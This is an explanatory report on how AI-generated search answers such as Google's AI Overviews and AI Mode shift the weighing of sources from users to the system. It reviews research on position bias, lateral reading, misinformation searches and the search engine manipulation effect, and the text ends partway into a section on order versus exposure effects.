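# Generated Search Answers and the User's Role in Weighing Sources

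## What changes when a generated answer takes the place of ranked results?

A web search engine compares a user's query with an index of pages that its software has collected in advance and returns the pages most likely to be useful. For most of the web's history, it returned them as ranked results, an ordered list of links, each with a title and a short extract. The user picked some links, read the pages and decided what to believe. Since about 2023, Google and other companies have offered generated answers. A generated answer is prose that a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) writes in reply to the query, usually from retrieved pages and with links to them. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, describe this as a shift from navigation, where people choose from a list of sources, to synthesis, where they read a single answer.

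Weighing sources means choosing which ones to read, judging their reliability, comparing them, resolving conflicts between them and drawing a conclusion. Ranked results leave most of this to the user. To generate an answer, the software must first select pages and draw a conclusion from them, so it does at least part of the weighing, whether or not the user repeats any of it afterwards.

### From the list to the answer

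Google's first search tool dates from August 1996. According to *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, a May 2026 radio broadcast by On Point, its central idea was that a page is probably useful if many other pages link to it. The order of the results therefore already reflected a judgement about the pages. But each page still appeared under its own name and in its own words, so a reader could see that ten results came from ten publishers.

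The featured snippet came next. It is an extract from one page that Google places above the ranked results as a direct answer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that snippets, summaries and similar boxes have taken up a growing part of Google's results page for over a decade. A snippet saves the user a click but still comes from a single named source. Even with snippets, the software took over some of the work of comparing sources. In 2022, Google began to check a snippet's large-type heading against other pages to see whether they agreed with it, as Moon reported in *Google’s Search AI Now Looks for General Consensus*.

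Google tested generated answers in 2023 under the name Search Generative Experience. Early answers could appear to confirm a false assumption in the user's question, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Rolls Out Updates To The Search Generative Experience Including Algorithm Improvements* (2023) covered Google's attempt to fix this. In 2024 Google launched AI Overviews, generated answers that usually sit above the ranked results on the ordinary results page. About a year later it added AI Mode, a conversational search in which the generated answer is the main content of the page. Google announced in *Just ask anything* that a follow-up question typed under an AI Overview now leads straight into AI Mode.

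Chatbots with search developed alongside these products. OpenAI's ChatGPT Search and the start-up Perplexity's service look up web pages and write a reply from them, and Microsoft has added answers from its Copilot assistant to its search engine, Bing. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* that people have to decide to use a chatbot, whereas an AI Overview appears by default to people who came for ordinary search.

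### How Google produces an answer

Google published an account of the process, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, in November 2026. Schwartz (2026) reproduces its main steps in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. As an example, suppose someone types "does magnesium help leg cramps at night".

Google's software first decides whether a query should get an AI Overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) summarises the company's stated test, which is that an overview should add something beyond the ordinary results and Google should have high confidence in its quality. Google does not publish the thresholds. AI Mode has no such test, because a user who opens it has asked for a generated answer.

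The search engine first ranks pages for the query as it always has. The system then checks that the top results are relevant, and the model receives snippets from them as the basis for the overview. Google refers here to snippets, not whole pages.

The model may then run further searches, which Google calls "query fan-out". Google's *AI in Search* describes this as breaking a question into subtopics and sending out many queries at once. For the cramp question, these might be "magnesium cramps older adults", "magnesium cramps pregnancy" and "magnesium supplement side effects". The user doesn't type these queries and normally doesn't see their result lists. An answer can therefore rest on pages that the list for the original query would not have contained. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the domains cited in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of results.

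Google describes the next step, writing the answer, as grounding. *Explaining grounding* (Rijo, 2026) defines this as connecting a model's output to retrieved material so that the answer rests on documents rather than on what the model learned in training. The model writes its text from the retrieved results and then links to pages that support it, which Google calls "corroboration". These links show the reader where to find support for a sentence, but not which retrieved pages disagreed with it.

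Google's systems also select which supporting links to display, balancing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources. The links may appear as small icons in the text, grouped cards or an expandable row. When Chapekis and colleagues collected results pages in April 2025, a desktop screen highlighted at most three sources beside an AI Overview, with a button for the rest, and a phone might show none until the user tapped "Show more". AI Mode arranges its links differently. When On Point's presenter asked it on air whether the US Supreme Court's rulings on the Voting Rights Act were good or bad for democracy, it gave arguments on both sides in short bullet points. A tiny icon beside one set of arguments linked only to Instagram, while a fuller list at the right of the page included the Washington Post and Wikipedia.

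### Who does the weighing

The magnesium query might return ten results, which are invented, like the query, and are not medical evidence. A supplement shop, a pharmacy chain and a health magazine recommend magnesium. A newspaper describes one small trial with a good outcome, and most contributors to a forum thread report relief. A review of many trials, however, finds little or no benefit in older adults. A national health service and a physiotherapist recommend stretching and don't mention magnesium. A hospital leaflet calls the evidence uncertain, and a pregnancy charity reports that trials in pregnant women disagree.

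With only the list, a user who counts the pages on each side finds five in favour, three against and two undecided. Weighing the sources gives a different result, because two of the five in favour sell magnesium, the forum has no comparison group, and a single small trial counts for less than a review of many trials. The reasonable conclusion from these ten pages is "probably not" for an older adult and "unclear" in pregnancy. The list lets users weigh the sources this way, but a hurried user may read only the shop's page because it came first.

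A generated answer placed above the list might read: "Magnesium may relieve night cramps in some people, but the evidence is mixed. Stretching before bed can also help." Every part of this has support somewhere in the ten pages. But "mixed" covers two different situations. In pregnancy, trial results conflict with each other, while in older adults they conflict with what shops claim. The model could equally have written, from the same pages: "Trials show little benefit in older adults, and in pregnancy their results conflict." Both versions could carry accurate citations, but they would leave an older reader with different beliefs about whether to buy the tablets. The model's choice of wording settles the conflict, and a person who sees only one version has no sign that the other was available.

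The list underneath still lets the user undo this, since it shows the shop and the review under their own names. Where there is only the answer, as in a chatbot, the user has just the links the system chose to support it. The user can at least ask "who says so?" or "what about people over 70?", which no list of links would answer directly. But the reply is another generated answer, with the same division of labour between system and user.

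| Task | Ranked results only | Generated answer above ranked results | Generated answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | The engine selects and orders the pages; the user decides which to open | The system chooses pages to write from; the user can choose again from the list | The system chooses; the user can open the pages it links |
| Judging reliability | Ranking makes a first cut; the user judges publisher, author and evidence | Ranking and the model determine what enters the answer; the user can still judge the listed pages | Ranking and the model do most of it; the user can judge the linked pages |
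| Comparing | The user, by opening several pages | The model, unless the user reads on below the answer | The model; the user can ask it for a comparison |
| Settling conflicts | The user | The model, through its wording; the user can reopen the question from the list | The model, through its wording; the user can question it |
| Concluding | The user | The model offers a conclusion; the user accepts it, rejects it or checks it | The model offers a conclusion; the user accepts it, rejects it or looks elsewhere |

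The right-hand column is a limiting case. AI Mode comes close to it but still puts links beside its answers. In the left-hand column, the search engine already plays a part in the top two rows, so software helped weigh sources before language models did, but its part in the lower three rows is new.

### How many people see generated answers, and how often

At its developer conference in May 2026, Google said AI Overviews reached 2.5 billion users and AI Mode more than one billion a month, according to iPhone in Canada's *Google Search Gets Its Biggest AI Upgrade in 25 Years* (2026). These figures measure how many people encounter the features, not how often a given search produces an answer or, for AI Overviews, whether users wanted one.

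The growth of AI Overviews is easier to establish. Aral and colleagues sent the same 12,000 queries to Google from 243 countries and territories in 2024 and again in 2025, so any change had to come from Google and not from people searching differently. AI Overviews appeared in 7 countries in 2024 and 229 in 2025, with France, Turkey and China among the exceptions. In the United States, the share of these queries with an AI Overview rose from 42% to 67%.

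Other researchers report much lower shares. Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults through March 2025. Agarwal and Sen (2026) used a Chrome extension to record the searches of about a thousand Americans for *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. Grossman and colleagues sent Google queries from prepared collections, as did Xu and colleagues.

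| Study | Queries | Date | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Searches by a panel of US adults | March 2025 | 18% |
| Aral and colleagues | Fixed set from nine collections, US results | 2025 | 67% |
| Grossman and colleagues | 5,000 queries from real users | December 2025 | 51.5% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Searches by study participants, desktop Chrome | January–February 2026 | about 42% |
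| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending queries | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |

Most of the spread comes from what is in the second column. Trending queries are those with a sudden rise in interest, and few of them are questions. Xu and colleagues found an AI Overview on 64.7% of question-form queries and 9.5% of the others. If *q* is the share of questions, then 0.647*q* + 0.095(1 − *q*) = 0.137, so *q* is about 0.076, or roughly one trending query in thirteen. If half of the queries had been questions and the two rates had stayed the same, AI Overviews would have appeared on 37% of all the queries.

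Whether Google shows an AI Overview depends more on what the person is looking for than on whether the query is phrased as a question. Grossman and colleagues rewrote a thousand questions as keywords, so that "when was the first cell phone call made" became "first cell phone call". The share that produced an AI Overview fell only from 86.2% to 76.5%. Overviews are more common when the person wants an explanation or a fact than when they want a particular website or a product. They appeared for 94.6% of queries from a collection of complex "explain it simply" questions, against 17.4% of shopping keywords. For trending queries, the same researchers found a rate of 8.1%, roughly in line with the 13.7% that Xu and colleagues found for similar queries using different tools.

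Agarwal and Sen's 42% is probably the best of these estimates of the share of an ordinary person's searches that return a generated answer, because it is based on recent searches that people typed during their own browsing. The participants, though, came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and had to use Google as their main search engine and browse actively on a desktop computer. The Pew panel represents the US population better, but its 18% predates much of the expansion.

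Studies disagree most strikingly about political searches. Xu and colleagues found markedly fewer AI Overviews on politically sensitive topics and suspect undisclosed editorial discretion at Google, while Grossman and colleagues found them on 93.8% of political queries. The most likely explanation is that "political" covers two kinds of search. Trending political queries tend to concern a person or event in that day's news, and Google said in 2024, in remarks published by 9to5Google, that it aims not to show AI Overviews for "hard news topics, where freshness and factuality are important". Other political queries concern standing controversies. One of the debate questions that Grossman and colleagues sent was "Should LGBT rights be protected by law?", which is long, asks for information and has years of web pages to draw on. Google's rule for news would not obviously apply to it. Grossman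 and colleagues' results fit this explanation well, since they found overviews on 8.1% of trending queries and 93.8% of political ones.

A policy change between December 2025 and the following spring could also have contributed. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) notes that Google kept revising its rules for showing overviews after the launch, and these revisions can be large. When Aral and colleagues ran identical queries in 2024 and 2025, the share of Covid queries that produced an AI Overview rose from 1% to 66%. They link the increase to the change of US administration, but their only evidence is the timing.

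### The model change of November 2026

All these measurements predate Google's latest change of model. Stein (2026) announced on November 12, 2026, in *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, that the new model was coming to Search worldwide. Schwartz (2026), citing the company's statements in *Google Search Gets Major Upgrade With Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, reported that it became the default in AI Mode and took over the hardest questions in AI Overviews. AI Mode had moved to Gemini 3.5 Flash only in May, according to Android Central's *Google is giving Search its biggest overhaul in 25 years*. Two AI Overviews on the same day may also come from different models, since Google sends harder questions to stronger ones.

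Google promises that the new model will understand long questions better, produce more comparison tables and use a wider fan-out that links to a broader range of sites. Older audits cannot confirm these claims. The model's effects are also hard for outsiders to isolate, as Schwartz complained, because it arrived a couple of days after Google had begun a general update of its ranking system, on which the generated answers also depend. If AI Overviews cite different pages in December 2026 than they did in the spring, either change could be the cause.

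## How much did people weigh sources when they had a ranked list?

People often weighed sources less than a ranked list allowed. Any account of what they lose with generated answers has to start from what they actually did with the list.

### Position bias

Position bias is the tendency to click and trust a result because it ranks high on the page, regardless of its quality. Researchers cannot detect it from clicks alone, because when most people open the first result, they may be deferring to the search engine, or the first result may be the best one. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher has to change the order of the results without telling the users.

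Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007), in *In Google we trust*, did this with American college students and concluded that the students' choices were "strongly biased towards links higher in position", even when the extracts there were less relevant. Five of the six researchers had already published detailed figures, apparently from the same experiment, in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005). They asked 22 students to answer ten questions, starting from Google with any query they liked. Half the questions required finding a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician, and the others required finding a fact, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is.

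A computer between the students and Google altered the results. One group saw Google's own order, a second saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the full list in reverse order. No student suspected anything. The eye tracker produced usable recordings for 16 of them, five or six to a group.

Separate judges then ordered the extracts by how promising they looked. The table adds together the groups with normal and swapped results and leaves out pages where the judges rated the top two equally.

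| More promising of the top two | Opened only the first | Opened only the second | Opened both | Opened neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first (64 pages) | 34 | 2 | 2 | 26 |
| The second (56 pages) | 15 | 9 | 4 | 28 |

Position affected which result students chose. When they opened just one of the two, they picked the better one 34 times out of 36 if it came first, but only 9 times out of 24 if it came second. They also responded to content, since they chose the first result less often when it was the weaker one, but they still chose it more than half the time.

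Eye tracking gives an idea of how much students compared results before clicking. In an earlier round with unaltered results, students who clicked the first result had looked at the second in 57% of cases and at the third in 30%. The tracker missed some glances, so the true figures are probably a little higher, but many clicks on the top result still involved no comparison with the one below it.

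Students who got the upside-down list noticed something was wrong with it. They looked at more extracts, and the average position of their clicks moved from 2.66 to 4.03. But Pan and colleagues report that these students still succeeded less often than the others. Guan and Cutrell (2007) found much the same in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*. When they moved the page people needed further down the list, people searched for longer and found it less often, especially when they were looking for information rather than a particular website.

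*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, by Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, reports a 2016 replication with 25 students in Germany that found a weaker effect of position. Google's top result drew about 80% of first clicks in its usual place, about 55% in second place and about 50% at the bottom of a reversed list. In the statistical analysis, position had more influence than relevance on what the students looked at, but much less on what they clicked.

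There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Many of the students were taking library and information courses, which may have taught them to search well. They also rated relevance themselves after finishing each task, so having clicked a result may have led them to rate it higher. Schultheiß and colleagues consider the students' own ratings an improvement on the original study's outside judges. With samples this small, the safest conclusion from the two experiments is that people used both the order and the extracts, in proportions that varied with the person and the task.

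Both experiments measured relevance, which is only loosely related to reliability. Someone looking for a bus company's route map has no conflicting sources to weigh. Position bias could have a larger or smaller effect when the sources differ in reliability.

### Rank against reputation

To separate the effect of a source from the effect of its rank, researchers have to vary both. Haas and Unkel (2017) did this in *Ranking versus reputation*, where they asked 222 university students to learn about working conditions in South Asia from prepared results pages. Each result came from a news site, a company, a research institute or a private blog, and its extract cited either a scientific study or a company spokesperson. These cues strongly affected how credible the students rated a result, so the students could evidently tell a good source from a doubtful one by its extract.

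In an earlier experiment with 247 participants, *Credibility and Search Engines* (Unkel and Haas, 2015) examined which search results people chose to open. The experiment varied each result's rank, the reputation of its source, the neutrality of its message and recommendations from other users. People were more likely to select higher-ranked results. Reputation also affected their choices, but neutrality and recommendations did not. Together, the two experiments suggest that people can judge sources when asked to, but make limited use of that ability when deciding what to read.

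Unkel and Haas offer two explanations. Users may not realise that quality should concern them, or they may care about quality but assume the search engine has already put the best results on top. Hargittai, Fullerton and colleagues (2010) give some support to the second explanation. The young adults they studied put considerable trust in the search engine and did not judge a page only by its own features.

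Users have some reason to trust a ranking. It carries information about quality, and a user with two minutes to spare may do better to follow it than to guess. But a person who relies on the ranking to judge sources has no independent way to notice when it is wrong.

### Lateral reading

Professional fact-checkers, by contrast, soon leave an unfamiliar site and open new browser tabs to find what others say about the organisation behind it. This is called lateral reading. Its opposite, vertical reading, means staying on the page and judging it by its contents and appearance. In the invented magnesium search, a vertical reader would look at the health magazine's tone, references and design, while a lateral reader would search for the magazine's name and might learn that a supplement maker owns it.

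Wineburg and McGrew (2019), in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, watched 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. Although historians evaluate documents professionally, they and the students often read vertically, staying within a site to judge it, and fell for official-looking logos and domain names. The fact-checkers reached better-founded conclusions in a fraction of the time. They also tended to look through a results page before opening any result, a habit that the researchers call click restraint and that is nearly the opposite of position bias.

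Few young people weigh sources without being taught to. In *Students' Civic Online Reasoning*, Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave 3,446 American high-school students a series of tasks to complete with a live internet connection. In one task, about a climate-change website with ties to the fossil-fuel industry, 96% of the students did not consider why those ties might make the site less credible.

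*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2022) compared 271 high-school students who had six 50-minute lessons on these techniques with 228 in ordinary classes in the same school district. The students who had the lessons improved significantly at judging the credibility of online material. This is good evidence that ordinary people can learn the skill, but weaker evidence that they keep using it at home, where nobody has asked them to evaluate anything.

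### When checking makes things worse

Lateral reading works only if the search turns up something better than the suspect page. Media-literacy advocates often give simpler advice, which Nieman Lab describes as opening new tabs and looking for confirmation or debunking. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested that advice in five experiments between 2019 and 2021, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*.

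The researchers picked popular news articles from mainstream and low-quality outlets, mostly within a day or two of publication, and paid professional fact-checkers to rate them. In the first experiment, one group of Americans rated the articles straight away, and another was asked to look for evidence online first. The first group called a false or misleading article true about 30% of the time. Asking people to search first raised that figure by 5.7 percentage points.

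In the second experiment, each person rated an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called an article false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to true. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed in the other direction. The rise in false belief was similar when a new group searched months after publication, when corrections should have been easier to find. It was also similar for articles about Covid-19. The rise was largest, at 10.7 points, in the fifth experiment, where the researchers could check that people had searched.

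That experiment also recorded Google's top ten results. Among people who looked up a false article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those who looked up a true one. False belief rose among people whose results were at least one-tenth unreliable, but not among those who saw only very reliable sites. This fits the idea that poor results mislead people but doesn't prove it, because the researchers randomly assigned people to search or not, but could not assign the results they saw.

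Those results depended heavily on the words people typed. About 9% of queries copied the article's headline or web address, and 77% of these returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. One article warned of an "engineered famine". No search that included "famine" without "engineered" before it returned an unreliable site, but 63% of searches for "engineered famine" did. Reliable publishers are unlikely to use the phrase, so searching for it leads to outlets that repeat the story. Aslett and colleagues call such a gap in reliable coverage a data void. A user who compares five pages there and finds that they agree may still be relying on one source, because low-quality outlets often copy from each other.

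Searching raised belief in true articles as well, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth. People seem to have taken similar coverage elsewhere as confirmation, whether or not it was independent. That habit could do more good than harm for someone who mostly reads true news.

The finding about false news is also less certain than five positive results suggest. The fact-checkers often disagreed, and the effect was weaker for articles on which they agreed most. When the researchers kept only the articles whose verdict would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had changed their vote, the effect on whether people called them true was no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments. In the fifth experiment, 62% of the people assigned to search dropped out, compared with 20% of the others, although those who stayed were similar in the two groups.

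A smaller experiment had the opposite result. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos before and after searching online, and their average credibility rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They already had little faith in the videos, which may have led them to look for rebuttals. Searching to check a claim doesn't always backfire, but it is much less dependable than the standard advice implies.

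### What people chose from the list

All these people were following instructions. In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022; final version in *Nature*, 2023), Robertson, Green and colleagues recorded what Americans did on their own around the 2018 and 2020 elections. A browser extension saved the Google results pages they saw, 105,327 pages from 276 people in the first round and 227,659 from 459 in the second. The researchers compared the news sites on those pages (exposure) with those people visited from Google (follows) and with all the news sites they visited by any route (engagement).

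Each news site's score runs from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. The table gives the gap in scores between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat.

| News sites | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown by Google | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Followed from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

For comparison, 0.134 is the distance between Fox News and the further-right Breitbart. Google showed the two sides fairly similar news. The small difference came largely from who they were and what they had searched for. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said in Rutgers' *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?* that Google surfaces polarising content "evenly among users with different political views".

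People chose among the results rather than simply working down from the top, since the second row of the table would otherwise look much like the first, and it doesn't. However, after the researchers allowed for the wording of queries, only strong Republicans differed consistently from independents, following more right-leaning sites. Strong Democrats showed no consistent difference.

Choosing for themselves did not always lead people to better sources. In 2020, unreliable news sites appeared on 0.72% of the results pages that the average participant saw, but made up 2.03% of that person's follows. A small group, 7.2% of participants, accounted for 90% of all follows to unreliable news. Some of them may have weighed the sources and come to an unusual view of which ones deserve trust, while others may just have clicked on a name they liked, and the two look the same in a browser log.

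These unreliable sites were much less common than in the experiments by Aslett and colleagues, mainly because few everyday searches are about dubious news stories. Ranking seems to have protected people reasonably well in ordinary use, but much less well when they checked something false.

### Which of the five tasks did users perform?

The search engine's ranking narrowed the field to a handful of results near the top, and users picked among those by relevance, political preference and, to a lesser degree, reputation. Users also had a large influence on the list itself, because the words of their query helped determine which sources could appear on it.

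People mostly relied on the ranking rather than judging reliability themselves. The students in Haas and Unkel's experiments could judge reliability from an extract, but without a prompt or some training, such judgments had only a modest influence on what people opened.

People seem to have compared sources even less often, at least beyond the extracts. Comparing two pages requires opening both, but the students who saw Google's normal order in the experiment by Joachims and colleagues averaged only 0.80 clicks per query. The average in the German replication was 1.4 clicks per task. The questions were easy, however, and people may open more pages when deciding about an operation or a mortgage, which none of these experiments tested.

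Users had to settle conflicts between sources themselves, but someone who opened only one page would often not have known there was a conflict. In the experiments on false news, people who looked further tended to be swayed when pages agreed, without finding out whether the pages were independent.

Users also drew their own conclusions, though someone who read only one page may have done little more than accept what it said. For that person, a generated answer replaces one author's account, which the search engine had already selected. It replaces far more work for a fact-checker, a student who has learned to read laterally, or anyone who looks further down the list because the top results seem wrong.

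## How does the order of search results change what people believe?

If one side of a dispute happens to rank first, someone who opens only the top few results will read mostly that side. Position bias explains why people click those results, but not whether reading them changes their opinions. Epstein and Robertson (2015) tested this with undecided voters in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, and the voters moved towards whichever candidate the order favoured. The researchers named this the search engine manipulation effect and argue that it could also arise without a manipulator, if a ranking system happened to favour one candidate.

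### Five experiments with a biased list

Epstein and Robertson built Kadoodle, a mock search engine that looked like Google but let them set the order of the results. It offered 30 real results, six to a page, each leading to a copy of the original web page. The team disabled the links on those copies to keep participants inside the experiment, according to *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), testimony to the US Senate that reprints the 2015 paper.

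In the first four experiments, Americans researched the 2010 Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. The researchers chose it because the participants were unlikely to have a view already. Three independent observers rated the pages, and the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three lists. One list began with the pages most favourable to Gillard and ended with those most favourable to Abbott, another reversed that order, and a control list favoured neither. All participants could open the same 30 pages.

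The participants first read short biographies of both candidates, rated them and said how they would vote. They then searched for up to 15 minutes and answered the same questions again.

From the second experiment on, the researchers masked the bias by swapping one result near the top with an opposing one from near the bottom. The opposing result appeared fourth on the first page in experiment 2 and third, where it was more noticeable, in experiments 3 and 4. The other five results on that page still favoured the same candidate.

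Experiment 5 took place during India's 2014 parliamentary election, with 2,150 undecided, English-speaking voters who had not yet voted. Each saw a list that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi, and there was no neutral list. These voters, unlike the Americans, knew the candidates well.

| Experiment | Participants | Rise in supporters of the favoured candidate | Shift in percentage points | Showed no awareness of bias |
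|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. San Diego, unmasked | 102 | 48.4% | 22.1 | 75% |
| 2. San Diego, light mask | 102 | 63.3% | 27.9 | 85% |
| 3. San Diego, stronger mask | 102 | 36.7% | 16.2 | 100% |
| 4. US, online, stronger mask | 2,100 | 37.1% | 18.6 | 91.4% |
| 5. India, during the election | 2,150 | 10.6% | 3.6 | 99.5% |

The percentage points come from the counts in the paper, which itself reports the effect only as a rise in supporters.

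### What the headline percentage measures

Epstein and Robertson call that rise vote manipulation power, or VMP. If *x* people in the groups with biased lists support the favoured candidate before searching and *x′* do afterwards, then VMP = (*x′* − *x*)/*x*. For example, if the candidate has 50 supporters out of 100 people before the search and 70 after it, VMP is 20/50, or 40%, but the candidate's share of the vote has risen by only 20 percentage points.

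This gap widens as initial support gets smaller. If 10 supporters out of 100 become 14, VMP is again 40%, but the net gain is only four people. This matters for the Indian result because, with three candidates, only about a third of the participants supported the favoured one at the start. The number of supporters rose from 728 to 805 out of 2,150 participants.

Epstein and Robertson defend the measure as what someone trying to rig an election would want to know, but readers can easily mistake it for the share of voters who changed their minds. In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig points to Epstein's statements in articles and interviews that "as many as 80% of voters in some demographic groups" can be shifted. The 80% is the VMP of moderate Republicans in experiment 4, the highest among many overlapping subgroups. If half of them had supported the favoured candidate at first, a VMP of 80% would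 mean a net gain of 40 people in every 100. Epstein's group makes the same mistake in *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, which describes the 2015 experiments as shifting the preferences of between 20% and 80% of undecided voters.

The 2015 paper also claims that biased rankings can shift preferences "by 20% or more", but the Indian experiment came close to that figure only after the researchers removed 56 people with "oppositional responses", which raised VMP from 10.6% to 19.8%. According to the counts, these people had supported the favoured candidate and then abandoned him, so leaving them out was bound to raise the figure. The researchers justify this by arguing that a search engine with personalised rankings would not send biased lists to such people, but it would have to identify them in advance.

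The effect among Americans was large even in percentage points. Spending at most fifteen minutes with a reordered list of search results moved a net of nearly one in five towards a candidate they had barely heard of.

### Warnings and alternated results

In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 2015 British election and tried to weaken the effect. They recruited 3,600 people in 39 countries, 86% of them in the United States, and divided them equally among three versions of the search engine. One version had no warning, another had a banner showing which candidate the rankings favoured, and the third had the banner and a note beside each result showing which candidate that result favoured.

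Vote manipulation power (VMP) was 39.0% without a warning, close to the earlier American figure. A warning banner reduced it to 22.1%, and the banner with notes reduced it to 13.8%. Only alternating between pages favoring David Cameron and pages favoring Ed Miliband prevented the effect altogether. The researchers compare this alternation to an equal-time rule in broadcasting.

Participants who saw the notes spent more time on lower results, and their clicks jumped at the sixteenth result, where the list switched from one candidate to the other. The researchers think these deeper searches explain why the detailed warning worked better.

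The same study casts doubt on the finding that hardly anyone notices the bias. In both papers, the researchers asked whether anything about the search had bothered participants, and counted people as aware only if they answered with words such as "biased" or "slanted". They avoided asking directly about bias because the question might have suggested it. But even among people who saw a banner saying the rankings were biased, only 21.5% met this definition. The method must miss many people who know about the bias, so the last column of the table above probably overstates how well the bias was hidden.

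Noticing the bias did not protect people who had no warning. Among them, those who showed awareness of the bias had a VMP of 67.9%, against 36.8% for the rest. Epstein and Robertson, who had seen a similar pattern in 2015, suggested that people trust search engines so much that they take a lopsided ranking as confirmation that the favoured candidate is better. That is possible, but the researchers did not randomly assign who would notice the bias, and those who did may also have read more attentively and so absorbed more of what the pages said.

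### Topics other than elections

Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, used the same method with 1,137 Americans who said they had no strong views on the topic. The number of people holding the favoured opinion rose by 25.0% on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, by 30.9% on fracking, and by 17.8% on whether people are born gay or choose to be. In the artificial intelligence experiment, that number rose from 124 to 155 of the 246 people shown biased lists, an increase of 12.6 percentage points.

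The list that put warnings about artificial intelligence first moved opinion by 1.6 points on an 11-point scale, while the list that put favourable pages first moved it by only 0.37. Participants already leaned towards the favourable view, so the second list had less to change.

Most of these replications come from one laboratory. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, another of its studies, found a VMP of 44.1% among people who used the ordinary list. But *This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments by other teams in which biased results changed opinions about vaccination and medical treatments. The effect is well established for people with weak opinions who read from a strongly biased list. It is less clear how large the effect is outside such experiments.

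### From a mock search engine to a real election

Participants in these experiments did research because they were asked to, and in the 2017 study they could not choose or change the query. Epstein and Robertson reply that people behaved on Kadoodle much as they do elsewhere, since the pattern of clicks by rank closely matched a record of about 300 million clicks on a commercial search engine (a correlation of 0.90). This is good evidence that the clicking was realistic. But the experiments could not show that any real search engine sorts its results so thoroughly by candidate, because the researchers supplied the bias.

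The measurements also came straight after a single search. Epstein and Robertson concede that the effect may be temporary, but they expect repeated exposure over weeks or months to strengthen it. Epstein's group later reported larger shifts as people saw more content biased in the same direction, in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*. This partly answers the objection, but a voter in a real campaign is likely to hear from the other side between searches.

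The Indian experiment comes closest to testing the effect against rival information, because its participants had lived through months of campaigning. The shift there was 3.6 points, compared with 18.6 for Americans judging Australian politicians. The two results are hard to compare, because the Indian election had three candidates and the researchers said they had a limited understanding of Indian politics. VMP rose from 9.5% to 12.3% when a local consultant helped them adjust the rankings partway through. Still, experiment 4 also suggests that knowledge weakens the effect. VMP was 38.7% among people who said they knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who said they knew more.

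Epstein and Robertson also reply that a candidate can answer an opponent's television advertisement with another one, but can do nothing about the order of results on a search engine that most of the country uses. This is a fair point about search, but the candidate can still reach the same voters by other means.

As for participants without firm views, the researchers chose them deliberately, since undecided voters can settle a close election. To estimate how close it would have to be, they use the formula

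*W* = *i* × *u* × VMP,

where *W* is the largest winning margin that biased rankings could overturn, *i* is the share of voters who use the internet, and *u* is the share of those who are undecided. The formula assumes two candidates with equal support among the undecided. With a VMP of 25%, the favoured candidate gains 12.5% of undecided voters and the opponent loses the same number, so the margin between them moves by 25% of that group. If 80% of voters are online and 10% of those are undecided, *W* is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 2% of the vote.

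With the Indian VMP of 10.6%, the same formula gives a margin of 0.85%. In an evenly divided three-way race, the margin would be half of the two-candidate figure, or about 0.4%. The paper gives three-quarters because its derivation wrongly starts each candidate with half of the votes instead of a third. All these estimates also assume that every undecided internet user sees the biased rankings and that the effect lasts until polling day.

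The paper notes that nearly a quarter of national elections are won by margins under 3%. Overturning a 3% margin with the same shares of internet users and undecided voters would take a VMP of 37.5%, roughly what Americans showed when the candidates were unfamiliar. Epstein (2016), in *The power of Big Data to control the outcome of elections*, wrote that Google "has already been determining the outcomes of upwards of 25 percent" of the world's national elections. The experiments do not support this claim, which would require evidence that Google's rankings favoured the winners of those elections and that enough undecided voters saw those rankings and changed their votes.

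Smithsonian Magazine reported that Google responded to the 2015 paper by saying it has an interest in delivering only unbiased results because its reputation depends on trust. That response addresses deliberate manipulation better than unintended bias, which could occur without anyone at the company wanting it or knowing about it.

### Order or exposure?

Researchers disagree about why a biased list of search results changes opinions. One explanation is an order effect, in which people give a page more weight because it ranks high or because they read it early. Another is an exposure effect, in which people adopt the majority view among the pages they read, and the ranking matters only because it influences which pages they read.

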